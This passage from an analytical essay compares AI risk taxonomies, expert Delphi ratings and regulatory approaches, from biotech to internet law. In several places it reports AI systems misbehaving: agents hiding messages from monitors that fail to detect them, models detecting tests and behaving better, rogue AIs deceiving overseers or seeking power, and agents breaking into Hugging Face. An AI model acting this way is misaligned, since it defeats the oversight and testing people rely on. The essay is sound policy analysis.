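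*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used the MIT categories in its survey of experts, tries in a footnote to separate cyberattacks and weapons from dangerous capabilities. A harm belongs in the first category if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and in the second if it could happen through misuse, misalignment or accident alike. According to the footnote, however, the two categories overlap in practice, and an AI system helping to make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

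The MIT description names eight capabilities, some far more useful to people than others. A terrorist could obviously use weapons design but would gain little from a system's situational awareness, which includes knowing whether anyone is testing or watching it. That awareness would greatly help a system that behaves badly when it isn't being watched. A person using AI to design weapons is an amplified risk, while a misaligned system that hides its behaviour is an AI-specific one.

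The repository's coding obscures this mixture. The coders attributed 90% of the entries on dangerous capabilities to AI systems, the highest share for any subdomain, and 7% to humans. They followed the wording of the original frameworks, which usually attribute the capability to the AI system. Yet the MIT description lists malicious people first among the possible causes of mass harm.

Autonomous weapons raised the same difficulty. An early draft of the taxonomy listed them among the failures and safety problems of AI systems. The final version puts them under misuse because Slattery and colleagues attribute the harm mostly to the people who control the weapons, while accepting that such a weapon could also fail by itself. This moved the same weapons from a domain where every category is AI-specific on the lenient reading to one where none is.

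*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, but warns that most real risks will combine them. The separation is still useful for combined risks. If a criminal gives an agent a harmful task and the agent goes further than the criminal intended, the police can deal with the criminal, but the developer has to find out why the agent overstepped.

### Engineered animals, post offices and price-fixing

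The MIT description of AI welfare concerns beings that might be able to suffer and might therefore have rights. It would also fit engineered animals. In the 1980s, Harvard researchers engineered a mouse prone to cancer, and the university patented it. People created the mouse only to use it, and it was useful because it got ill. An AI system that could suffer would be a new kind of victim, but people would have wronged it in a familiar way, so the category is not AI-specific on the strict reading.

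A vet can judge a mouse's pain from its posture and face, and nobody taught the mouse to look that way. But a language model's statements about its own pain are poor evidence either way, because it learned to write about pain from human text and its developer can train it to describe feelings or to deny having them. Animal welfare rules rely on inspectors who can recognise suffering, so copying those rules for AI would not be enough.

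AI welfare confused the experts in the Delphi study too. The severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, and the experts disagreed about whether they were considering harm to AI systems or to people. The team left AI welfare out of its main figures and cautioned readers against taking its low ratings as a sign that it is unimportant.

The category "lack of transparency" applies to bureaucracies as well as models. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, in cases that relied on accounting software that could make money appear to be missing. The Post Office insisted that the software was reliable. It was conventional software, and engineers who understood its faults could have been asked about them. A public inquiry eventually questioned the engineers and published the documents.

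Slattery and colleagues list company secrecy among the reasons why AI systems are hard to understand. AI companies share this problem with the Post Office, and an inquiry could deal with it in the same way, by requiring disclosure. However, a developer could hand over the weights, the training data and every internal email, and still be unable to explain fully why its model had refused someone a mortgage. Transparency laws that only require disclosure would fix the secrecy but leave this second problem unsolved.

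Multi-agent risks closely resemble risks in markets and on roads. Slattery and colleagues divide them into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In their example of miscoordination, driving models had learned either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. The models blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all of them had the goal of clearing a path. Human drivers from the two countries might also block each other.

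Collusion shows more clearly what AI adds. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices. He and some competitors had agreed on prices and used software to keep to them, so there was an agreement for prosecutors to find. Slattery and colleagues warn that AI systems may learn to collude simply because it is the most profitable strategy. The sellers might then never have agreed to anything, and a law against price-fixing agreements would not cover them. Slattery and colleagues also cite evidence that advanced language models can hide messages to one another in ordinary text, and that equally capable monitoring systems fail to detect these messages.

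### Which categories the frameworks leave out

AI welfare appears in 3% of the 74 frameworks and multi-agent risks in 7%, the two lowest shares of any category. Both are AI-specific on the lenient reading, but the other categories don't suggest a general neglect of the risks that depend most on AI.

| Class on the lenient reading | Average share of frameworks | Most often listed | Least often listed |
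|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific (12 categories) | 36% | Unfair discrimination (63%) | AI welfare (3%) |
| Generic or amplified (12 categories) | 35% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%) | Unequal performance and loss of a shared reality (16% each) |

The two averages are practically the same. The strict reading doesn't support the idea either, because conflicting goals appear in 49% of frameworks, more than all but five other categories.

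AI system safety appears in 78% of frameworks, the highest share of the seven domains. But a framework counts toward a domain if it includes any one of the domain's subdomains, and AI system safety has six. The socioeconomic and environmental domain also has six and appears in 77%, while misinformation has two and appears in 47%. Most frameworks therefore include something about AI systems failing, often robustness (56%) or conflicting goals, but they may not cover the domain well.

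The number of frameworks that cover a risk probably has more to do with how long researchers have worked on it than with how much it depends on AI. Discrimination and robustness are among the most widely listed categories, and IBM had methods for testing fairness, explainability and resistance to attack before generative AI became common. In contrast, all five frameworks that include multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025, and one of them covers only those risks. AI welfare fits this explanation less well, since one of the two frameworks that mention it appeared in 2016.

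These gaps matter most to a company that uses a single framework as its checklist. The median framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest covers 20.

The repository attributes 42% of risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, and these attributions match the lenient classes fairly well. The coders attributed at least half of the entries to AI systems in nine of the 12 AI-specific categories, but in only one of the other 12 (unequal performance). The exceptions are serious, because a regulator who used attribution to AI systems to find AI-specific risks would miss most entries on attacks on AI systems, loss of human agency and AI welfare.

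### The International AI Safety Report

A different scheme might give a different result, so it is worth sorting two more. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, has eight categories in three groups. The same two readings give these classes:

| Group | Category | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Amplified |
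| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | Amplified |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | Amplified |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | Amplified |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | Amplified or AI-specific |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | AI-specific |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | Amplified |
| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | Amplified |

One of the report's categories is AI-specific on the strict reading and two are on the lenient reading, both of them malfunctions. The count changes less between readings than it did for the MIT taxonomy because the report already groups what people do with AI separately from what goes wrong inside it.

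The row on human autonomy differs from the MIT table, where loss of human agency has two classes, because Bengio and colleagues describe a narrower set of harms. They describe people who think less critically when they rely on AI tools, accept AI output without checking it, or become lonelier while using companion apps. Pilots trusted faulty instruments long before chatbots existed, so the comparison with ordinary software holds.

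On the lenient reading, a quarter of these categories are AI-specific, compared with half of those in the MIT taxonomy. The share can be this low in a report on "emerging risks" because an old crime counts as emerging if a new model makes it easier to commit. Of the four subjects that the 2026 edition dropped (bias, privacy, copyright and the environment), only the first two are AI-specific on the lenient reading, so restoring all four would make the total four out of 12.

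### Hendrycks's four sources of catastrophe

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts risks by four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It describes these causes as intentional, structural, accidental and internal, respectively.

Organisational risks are the most clearly generic category in the three schemes. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate them with the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In 1986 engineers warned that the seals on Challenger's booster rockets might fail in cold weather, but managers launched the shuttle anyway. An AI company could ignore its safety staff in the same way. The remedies that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, such as outside audits and several layers of defence, also come largely from older industries.

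The rogue AIs category is AI-specific on both readings. It includes systems that pursue a flawed objective to extremes, drift towards new goals, seek power or deceive their overseers. Hendrycks and colleagues call these problems "more technical" than the other three sources of risk, which fits the idea that the remedy has to change the system itself.

Malicious use and the AI race are amplified and generic on the strict reading, but each contains something that needs AI. Malicious use includes deliberately releasing an uncontrolled AI agent. Unlike the virus that Armand-Delille released and could not recall, such an agent could look for a new plan when its first one failed. The section on the AI race includes companies and armies handing control to AI systems because their rivals have done so. On the lenient reading, three of the four sources are therefore AI-specific. The classification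 of such broad categories is bound to depend on which reading is used.

In all three schemes, the only category that is AI-specific on the strict reading is the AI system that acts against people's wishes. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because the MIT team drew on both the Hendrycks paper and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and one author sorted all three schemes.

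### Would other people sort them the same way?

Nobody has tested whether independent coders would agree on these classes or on the underlying MIT categories. Those categories overlap, so some of the percentages would be different if the MIT team had put borderline risks in other categories.

Broad categories would make agreement between coders harder to reach and to interpret. The Delphi study notes that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing a tool anyone can buy. Two coders might put that category in the same class while thinking of different dangers.

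A test would also have to allow for chance agreement. If two people assigned classes at random in the strict reading's proportions of one generic, 22 amplified and one AI-specific, they would still agree on about 84% of the categories, because nearly all of them are amplified: (22/24)² + 2 × (1/24)² ≈ 0.84. With the lenient proportions, they would agree on about 46%. An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be barely better than chance on the strict reading but well above chance on the lenient one.

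Coders could avoid much of this trouble by sorting the 1,506 entries instead of the 24 categories. Many entries describe a single danger, such as a model that leaks personal details from its training data, so a coder would less often have to choose between two right answers.

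## What the distinction changes about priorities

A government with ten inspectors can't decide where to send them just by sorting risks into generic, amplified and AI-specific ones. It could have them check banks' defences against fraud, data centres' use of water, or AI developers' tests for unwanted goals. To choose, it needs to know how likely each harm is, how bad it would be, and how much difference an inspector would make.

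Most AI risks have no accident statistics, so researchers have asked experts to rate them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the MIT team's 24 categories, so the experts' ratings are easy to compare with the three classes.

### How the experts rated the risks

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds they read the group's ratings and reasons and can change their own. There were three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Every participant had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance.

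For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something harder to measure, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts divided the points once for a "business as usual" scenario, in which companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which companies and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

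Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks had the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5 each. Power centralization (3.47) and false information (3.44) were close behind. The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe for these five risks and two others.

| Risk | Class | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Amplified or AI-specific | 21.5% | 12% |
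| Weapons and cyberattacks | Amplified | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | Amplified | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI systems with conflicting goals (misalignment) | AI-specific | About 17% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | Amplified | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Generic | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | Amplified or AI-specific | 12.8% | 7% |

(The 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from a report on the study by PPC Land, a marketing news site.)

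Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the four in the table, plus inequality and unemployment at 11%. None of the 24 fell below 5%. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding the percentages together, because one disaster could count under several categories.

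### Ratings by class

On the strict reading, misalignment is the only AI-specific category, and it is not among the five risks the experts rated most severe. They gave it about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as environmental harm. Competitive dynamics, the only generic category in the taxonomy, tied for most severe. How much a risk depends on AI therefore seems to have little to do with how dangerous these experts think it is.

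Misalignment is also missing from the top five by severity, although the experts thought it more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe. The severity ranking uses an average, which counts mild outcomes as well as terrible ones. False information is almost certain to do some harm, whereas misalignment might do very little or a great deal.

The five-point scale hides much of this difference. From the second level up, each level's minimum financial loss is at least 100 times that of the level below. A risk certain to cost $1 billion scores 4. A risk equally likely to cost $10 million or $1 trillion also averages 4, but its expected cost is about $500 billion. A government that cares most about the worst outcomes should therefore give more weight to the chance of a catastrophe than to average severity.

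The experts did not think that AI-specific risks were the hardest to reduce, either. They estimated that mitigations would cut the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, or nearly half, but would cut the chance from environmental harm by less than a third. Both risks started at about 17%, so this difference can't be due to higher-rated risks having more room to fall, an effect the research team points out.

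A better explanation may be that the obstacles to reducing environmental harm are mostly political. Governments have known for decades how to limit pollution from power stations, but one expert expected nobody to tackle the problem in the current political situation. Another said power centralization persists because the companies developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such risks may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on models.

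Generic and AI-specific risks can also be stages of the same accident. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A developer afraid of losing a race may release a model before it has finished checking it for unwanted goals. One expert who expected mitigations to help with misalignment thought much of the improvement would come from slowing AI progress and rules that force laboratories to adopt basic security. Reducing a generic risk may therefore be one of the more practical ways to reduce an AI-specific one.

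### How far to trust the ratings

Small differences between the ratings mean very little. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the one for false information from 8.9% to 18.1%, so the intervals overlap even for the highest and lowest of the top five. These intervals show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and they don't account for the possibility that such experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

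An average can also hide deep disagreement. If one expert in five gave misalignment a 65% chance of causing a catastrophe and the rest gave it 5%, the average would be 17%. In their actual comments, experts described misalignment as anything from implausible with current kinds of AI to "rapidly catastrophic" if it occurred.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so a different group judged each risk, ranging from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who have spent years studying a danger may overrate it, or they may have chosen to study it because they were already worried.

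One question avoided this problem by asking everyone to choose, from the full list, up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), followed by power centralization (23.5%) and mass disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth (21.6% each). Four of these five are amplified risks on both readings, so familiar dangers still ranked highest when everyone considered the whole list.

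The word "catastrophic" caused more trouble because it covered harms of very different sizes, including a misaligned system killing everyone. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk by the highest level it reached for any type of harm, so a risk had to pass only one of ten thresholds to count as catastrophic. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already passed one, because they cost more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, their losses would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing.

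The study also did not estimate how much of each risk AI adds. One expert wondered whether to measure harm against a world without AI, and another said that environmental risk was severe before AI made it worse. When Slattery (2026) announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, people may be associating AI with dangers that it has not increased. A rating of 17% for environmental harm is hard to interpret without that comparison.

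The experts in the Delphi study specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. The study cites research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although the tournaments used a far stricter definition of catastrophe, about 800 million deaths. The Delphi ratings are still good evidence that specialists take familiar risks as seriously as new ones, but they are too rough to rank the leading risks.

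### The case for putting AI-specific risks first

If AI-specific risks aren't clearly larger, the case for tackling them first has to rest on neglect. It has three premises:

1. No existing institution is responsible for them.
2. Existing tools fail against them.
3. Mistakes may be irreversible.

If all three are true, an inspector could achieve more at an AI developer than at a bank, which already has a fraud department, a regulator and the police to help it.

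The first premise is partly true. Retraining a model is a job for its developer, not for the police or a bank. But a developer that delays a model to test it loses business to rivals, while most of the benefits go to other people, which is a good reason for outside inspection. Some familiar risks also have no one able to control them. For example, nobody has the power to stop two countries from racing to build more powerful AI, even though a national competition authority can break up a company.

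Some existing tools, such as patches and sample tests, work poorly against learned goals, but disconnecting an agent from the internet still works. The second premise also creates a problem, because if nobody has a tool that works, the first inspector may achieve nothing and the money might be better spent on research.

As for the third premise, a misaligned system that copied itself to computers around the world could be impossible to recall. But OpenAI was able to switch off the model that attacked Hugging Face, and many learned faults disappear after retraining. Familiar risks can be irreversible too, as when a species goes extinct or a dictator uses AI surveillance to prevent any future opposition. One expert in the Delphi study chose the three risks that seemed hardest to prevent or reverse, including overreliance on AI, which is an amplified risk.

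The premises therefore hold for some AI-specific risks and some familiar ones, so a regulator should check them for each risk. Whether a risk is AI-specific is only a clue to whether they hold. This clue is most useful for the second premise, because existing tools are more likely to fail against a risk with a new mechanism.

Some critics argue that talking about AI catastrophes distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this argument formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* and question several of its steps. One step is the claim that talk of extinction has increased investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on both present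 and future harms.

This is a fair reply to the claim that attention to one concern must come at the expense of the other, though a government with few inspectors still has to choose. But the choice between present and future harms is different from the choice between familiar and AI-specific ones. Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction, one of which is people misusing AI to make weapons, an amplified risk. A model that adds a nonexistent allergy to a patient's records has an AI-specific fault that could harm someone today.

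### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for concentrating on familiar harms. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, may transform society, but over decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they can make full use of it. This would give people time to find and correct faults. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They expect engineers to deal with deceptive models as they deal with other defects.

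Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore prioritize resilience, society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They argue that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, nothing in the request shows whether it is for an advertisement or a scam. An email filter can check who sent the message and where its links lead. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, because a fault in one of a few widely used models would affect more people. On this view, most of the ten inspectors should go to banks, hospitals and power companies.

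The two sides have since moved closer together. In a follow-up later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable. They then wrote an article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly overtakes people. Both groups agreed that alignment was an unsolved problem and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a few years.

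In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied to the original essay that people were already adopting AI quickly, including professionals whose employers had not approved it. They also objected to waiting to act until a risk is no longer speculative, because the proof might be the disaster itself, as it might under Grotto and colleagues' presumption.

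Some evidence from 2026 supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Models from 2025 gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory trial. Cheating rates also differ widely between developers' models, which suggests that better engineering can reduce cheating.

The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to fit into their account. Slow adoption gives society time to adapt only if AI does most of its damage after people adopt it. OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model before any hospital or bank has had a chance to prepare for it.

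In the incident, which happened outside a laboratory, learned agents pursued a harmful aim that nobody had given them. This doesn't show that misalignment will cause a catastrophe, but it is no longer reasonable to call the whole risk speculative. The recommendation to build resilience still holds, because stronger isolation and better protection of login details would have made the attack harder regardless of the agents' aim.

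### A worked ranking

Suppose a government is worried about two threats to its national payment network. In one, criminals use AI to break in, which is an amplified risk. In the other, an AI agent breaks in to pursue an aim it learned in training, which is an AI-specific risk. Either attack would cost $100 billion.

The remaining risk is the severity of the harm multiplied by the probability that AI adds and by the share that existing institutions (banks, police or regulators) wouldn't prevent.

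| | Criminals using AI | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Probability added by AI over five years, before institutions act | 4% | 2% |
| Share not covered by existing institutions | 20% | 70% |
| Remaining expected harm | $0.8 billion | $1.4 billion |

The misaligned agent ranks first although it is half as likely to attack, because existing institutions are much worse at stopping it. With these severities and probabilities, it stays first as long as its uncovered share is more than twice the criminals' share. Any one of the following changes would put the criminals first:

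- Existing institutions turn out to miss more than 35% of criminal attacks, perhaps because the police have too few specialists.
- AI adds less than about 1.1 percentage points to the probability of an attack by a misaligned agent.
- A criminal attack would cost more than $175 billion.

Nobody knows the real values well enough to rule out changes of this size. The Delphi ratings don't provide those values, because "business as usual" already assumes that existing institutions keep working. Multiplying the ratings by an uncovered share would therefore count the same protection twice.

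The ranking also changes if the government considers attacks that don't involve AI. Suppose there is a further 6% chance of a criminal attack without AI, and existing institutions miss 20% of those attacks too. A new defence that works against all criminals would then address $2 billion of expected harm, compared with $1.4 billion for the misaligned agent. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience.

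The government should also consider how much harm its money would prevent. If $10 million would remove a quarter of the $0.8 billion risk from criminals using AI, it would prevent $200 million of expected harm. If the same amount would remove only a tenth of the $1.4 billion risk from the agent, it would prevent $140 million. The criminals would again be the higher priority, even without counting attacks that don't use AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* doesn't cover which measures would work or what they would cost, so it can't be used to make this comparison.

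Sometimes the government can address both risks at once. If the payment network held unusually large transfers for an hour, its staff would have time to stop a theft by either a criminal or an AI agent. But only the developer could find out why the agent had tried to steal the money and stop other copies from trying the same thing elsewhere.

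## Regulating a technology or regulating a harm

If a government legally required a one-hour hold on large transfers, the rule would apply equally to a thief, an AI agent and a careless clerk. Such a rule is technology-neutral because it covers a type of conduct or harm, whatever tool someone uses. A rule that requires AI developers to test their models for unwanted goals is technology-specific because it applies only to people who make a particular technology.

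Much of the law is technology-neutral. Tricking someone out of their savings is fraud whether the fraudster uses a letter, a telephone or a cloned voice. Legislators write technology-specific rules when they think a technology has created a problem that general law can't handle. Lawyers argued about whether the internet had created such a problem, and American and European regulators reached different conclusions about genetic engineering.

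### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a US appeals court judge, argued that the internet needed hardly any law of its own. He pointed out that courts hear many cases about people selling horses, getting kicked by them and suing the vets who treat them. But he thought a student who wants to understand these cases should study contracts and negligence, because a course on "the law of the horse" would miss the principles that connect them. He likewise wanted lawyers to develop good general rules on intellectual property and then apply them to computer networks.

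Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, accepted Easterbrook's standard that a special subject should "illuminate the entire law". He wrote in the introduction to the published version of *The Law of the Horse*, "I am not defending the law of the horse." He argued that the internet meets the standard because it shows how much ordinary law depends on facts that nobody wrote into it.

General rules can stop working even if their wording still fits. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, gives the example of a ban on selling pornography to children. The ban works in a shop because the shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, even one in disguise, but a website at the time could not. Similarly, a shopper would notice an employee following her and writing down everything she looked at, and she could leave. A website can record the same information without her knowing, so she doesn't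 get that choice.

Easterbrook also argued that lawyers' predictions about technology are usually wrong and that his own knowledge of computer networks would be out of date within five years. Courts had not even settled when a researcher could photocopy a journal article. He therefore wanted clear rules that people could bargain around if legislators had guessed wrong.

Lessig replied that people designed the internet and can redesign it, so legislators can try to change the technology as well as the law. This argument doesn't require better predictions. He described four constraints on behaviour: law, social norms, prices and architecture, which on the internet means code. Law can work through the other three, for example by encouraging browsers that tell websites when the user is a child. Lessig warned that such measures can go too far. A digital identity card that also showed people's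 nationality would let governments control much more than children's access to pornography. People might also mistake a government's decision for a technical limit and never think of voting against it.

The disagreement about cost matters most for AI. Easterbrook accepted that cheaper copying might call for more prosecutors, but he saw no reason to change the substance of the law. Lessig's discussion of junk email suggests otherwise. A list of ten million addresses cost $100, or a thousandth of a cent per address, so an advertiser could profit even if almost everyone ignored the message. Postage had limited paper junk mail. Lessig suggested new rules, such as compulsory labels, to raise the cost of junk email.

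Easterbrook's advice suits generic risks and many amplified ones. Fraud with a cloned voice needs more investigators and better checks at banks, but not a new definition of fraud. The presumption that Grotto and colleagues put to NIST in 2021 is close to this advice. Lessig's examples show that the advice fails when a technology removes a fact that the old rule depended on. Face recognition removed the anonymity of crowds, so even an amplified risk can need a new law.

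### Product and process in biotechnology

Biotechnology is a good historical test because the United States and the European Union chose opposite approaches. In 1986 the White House told agencies to regulate engineered products under existing laws, according to the products' properties and uses. For example, engineered drugs went to the agency that already regulated drugs, as engineered pesticides did to the agency for pesticides. The European Union bases its regulation on the process used to make the organism. Its Directive 2001/18 covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that doesn't occur naturally through mating or recombination, and it requires a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone releases one.

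The American approach was meant to regulate products rather than the process used to make them, and it relied on existing experts and laws, but those laws had gaps. The Department of Agriculture could regulate an engineered plant only if it might pose a plant-pest risk, and in practice this often depended on whether the developer had used genetic material from a pest. In 2011 the department decided that it had no such power over a herbicide-tolerant lawn grass made by the company Scotts. Scotts had inserted the genes with a gene gun instead of the usual bacterium, which counts as a plant pest. Regulation had come to depend on a detail of the process, even though that detail did not affect whether the grass would spread or how much weedkiller people would put on it.

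The European approach covered every plant with genes from an unrelated species, so regulators didn't have to know first which traits were dangerous, which is an advantage when a technology is new. But the directive exempted plants made with older methods, such as using radiation to cause random mutations. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this exemption did not extend to newer methods such as gene editing. If one breeder edited a single gene in wheat and another made exactly the same change with radiation, only the edited wheat needed authorisation. No laboratory test can tell plants with identical DNA apart, according to the European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), so inspectors had to rely on what breeders told them.

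### How the two systems stand in 2026

The 2026 regulation moves the European Union much closer to judging the product. It creates two categories of plants made by gene editing and similar techniques:

- **Category 1** plants could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants.
- **Category 2** plants have more complex changes and stay under the older rules.

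Authorities assign a plant to a category based on the number, size and type of changes in the finished plant. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the new rules the most radical change to the EU's regulation of modified organisms in three decades. Critics at Inf'OGM say they deregulate the vast majority of the new plants while still defining them as genetically modified. Animals, microorganisms and plants with genes from unrelated species still fall under the 2001 rules, according to the European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)*. GMP+ International's *New EU regulation on new genomic techniques adopted* gives 17 July 2028 as the date the new rules start to apply.

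Herbicide tolerance shows how hard it is to give up a process trigger. Farmers who grow herbicide-tolerant crops carelessly can end up with resistant weeds or use more chemicals. According to the regulation's preamble, this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet the regulation keeps herbicide-tolerant plants under authorisation only if breeders used the new techniques. European farmers already grow herbicide-tolerant sunflowers bred by older methods, and these can cause the same problems.

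The US Department of Agriculture adopted a similar exemption in 2020. Its SECURE rule exempted engineered plants if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024) reports that at least 99 plants had received exemptions when a federal court in California struck down the rule on 2 December 2024. The court found "significant errors", including the department's failure to use its separate powers over noxious weeds. Those powers don't depend on whether a plant contains anything from a pest, so they might have covered a case like the lawn grass.

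The ruling concerned how the department had made and justified the rule, so it isn't evidence that the exempt plants were dangerous. Earlier decisions remained valid. For new plants the department returned to its previous system, and APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* records that the old procedures restarted between January and March 2025. (APHIS is the department's plant and animal health service.)

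Both histories suggest that legislators cannot be relied on to correct a badly chosen trigger quickly. According to Daily Intake's *Federal Court Vacates APHIS GMO Movement Rule* (2025), the SECURE rule came after nearly 15 years of proposals. It lasted less than five years. The European Union took eight years after the 2018 judgment to agree on a replacement, and its breeders must wait two more years to use it.

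Rules about how a product is made are easier to defend for AI models' learned goals than they were for gene-edited wheat. An authority can regulate plants by looking only at the product, because it can read a finished plant's DNA and count the changes. Nobody can read a model's goals from its weights, so the way a developer trained the model, including what the developer rewarded, is some of the best available evidence of what the model may have learned.

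### Treating a generic risk as specific to AI

Suppose a city requires landlords to check for racial discrimination whenever they use AI to choose tenants. A landlord who scores applicants with a spreadsheet formula doesn't have to check, even if the formula discriminates in the same way. That discrimination remains lawful unless another law prohibits it. If another law does, landlords who use AI may have to report on the same decision to two offices.

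The outcome of many cases would then depend on what counts as AI, and legal definitions differ considerably. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, report that South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its ability to imitate human thinking, while the European Union and the United States emphasise autonomy and the ability to produce predictions or decisions. A statistical formula that predicts missed rent payments might qualify under one definition but not the other, and a legal dispute over its status would delay any remedy for a tenant rejected because of it.

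A broad definition avoids some of these gaps but covers far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss a Texas bill that would have required written assessments of AI systems that influence important decisions, such as hiring. They argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. Such paperwork would deter people from using AI and do little for job seekers.

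### Treating an AI-specific risk as generic

General laws often rely on facts that hold for people and ordinary products but not for learned agents. The table gives three of them.

| What a general rule may rely on | Why this usually works | How a learned agent can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone intended the harm | A price-fixing ring has members who agreed to it | Agents can collude or break into a company without anyone asking them to |
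| The product stays as it was when the regulator approved it | A packet of tablets doesn't gain new effects on the shelf | New tools, updates or more computing time can change what a system is able to do |
| Tests show how the product will behave in use | A car can't tell that it is in a crash test | A model may recognise the test and behave better than usual |

The intent problem is the easiest to solve within existing law. Negligence requires only that someone failed to take reasonable care, and some rules on defective products don't even require that. A court could hold a developer responsible for an agent's break-in without finding that anyone intended it.

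Unreliable tests are harder to deal with. If a regulator approves a model because it passed a safety test, and the model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, the approval itself does harm, because a hospital that would have closely monitored an unapproved system may stop checking an approved one. Writing the rule in more general language wouldn't help, because the regulator would still rely on the same test.

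Rules for users have a similar weakness. A government could regulate what hospitals and banks do with AI, as it does with other software, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users generally can't detect a harmful tendency that a model acquired in training. Users may even be its victims, for example if the system defrauds them.

### Regulating the developer

Legislators who decide that AI needs its own rules must still choose what triggers them. The usual alternative to regulating uses of AI is to regulate models with particular features. The most common feature is training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended it as the most suitable measure then available, because regulators can quantify it and it tends to rise with a model's abilities and risks.

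That link between training compute and capability weakened within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was better at programming and mathematics than many larger ones. It had learned to work through a problem at length before answering, so some of its performance came from computing done after training, which a regulator who counts only training compute would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that compute is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether the total should include failed training runs or the compute another model used to write the training data.

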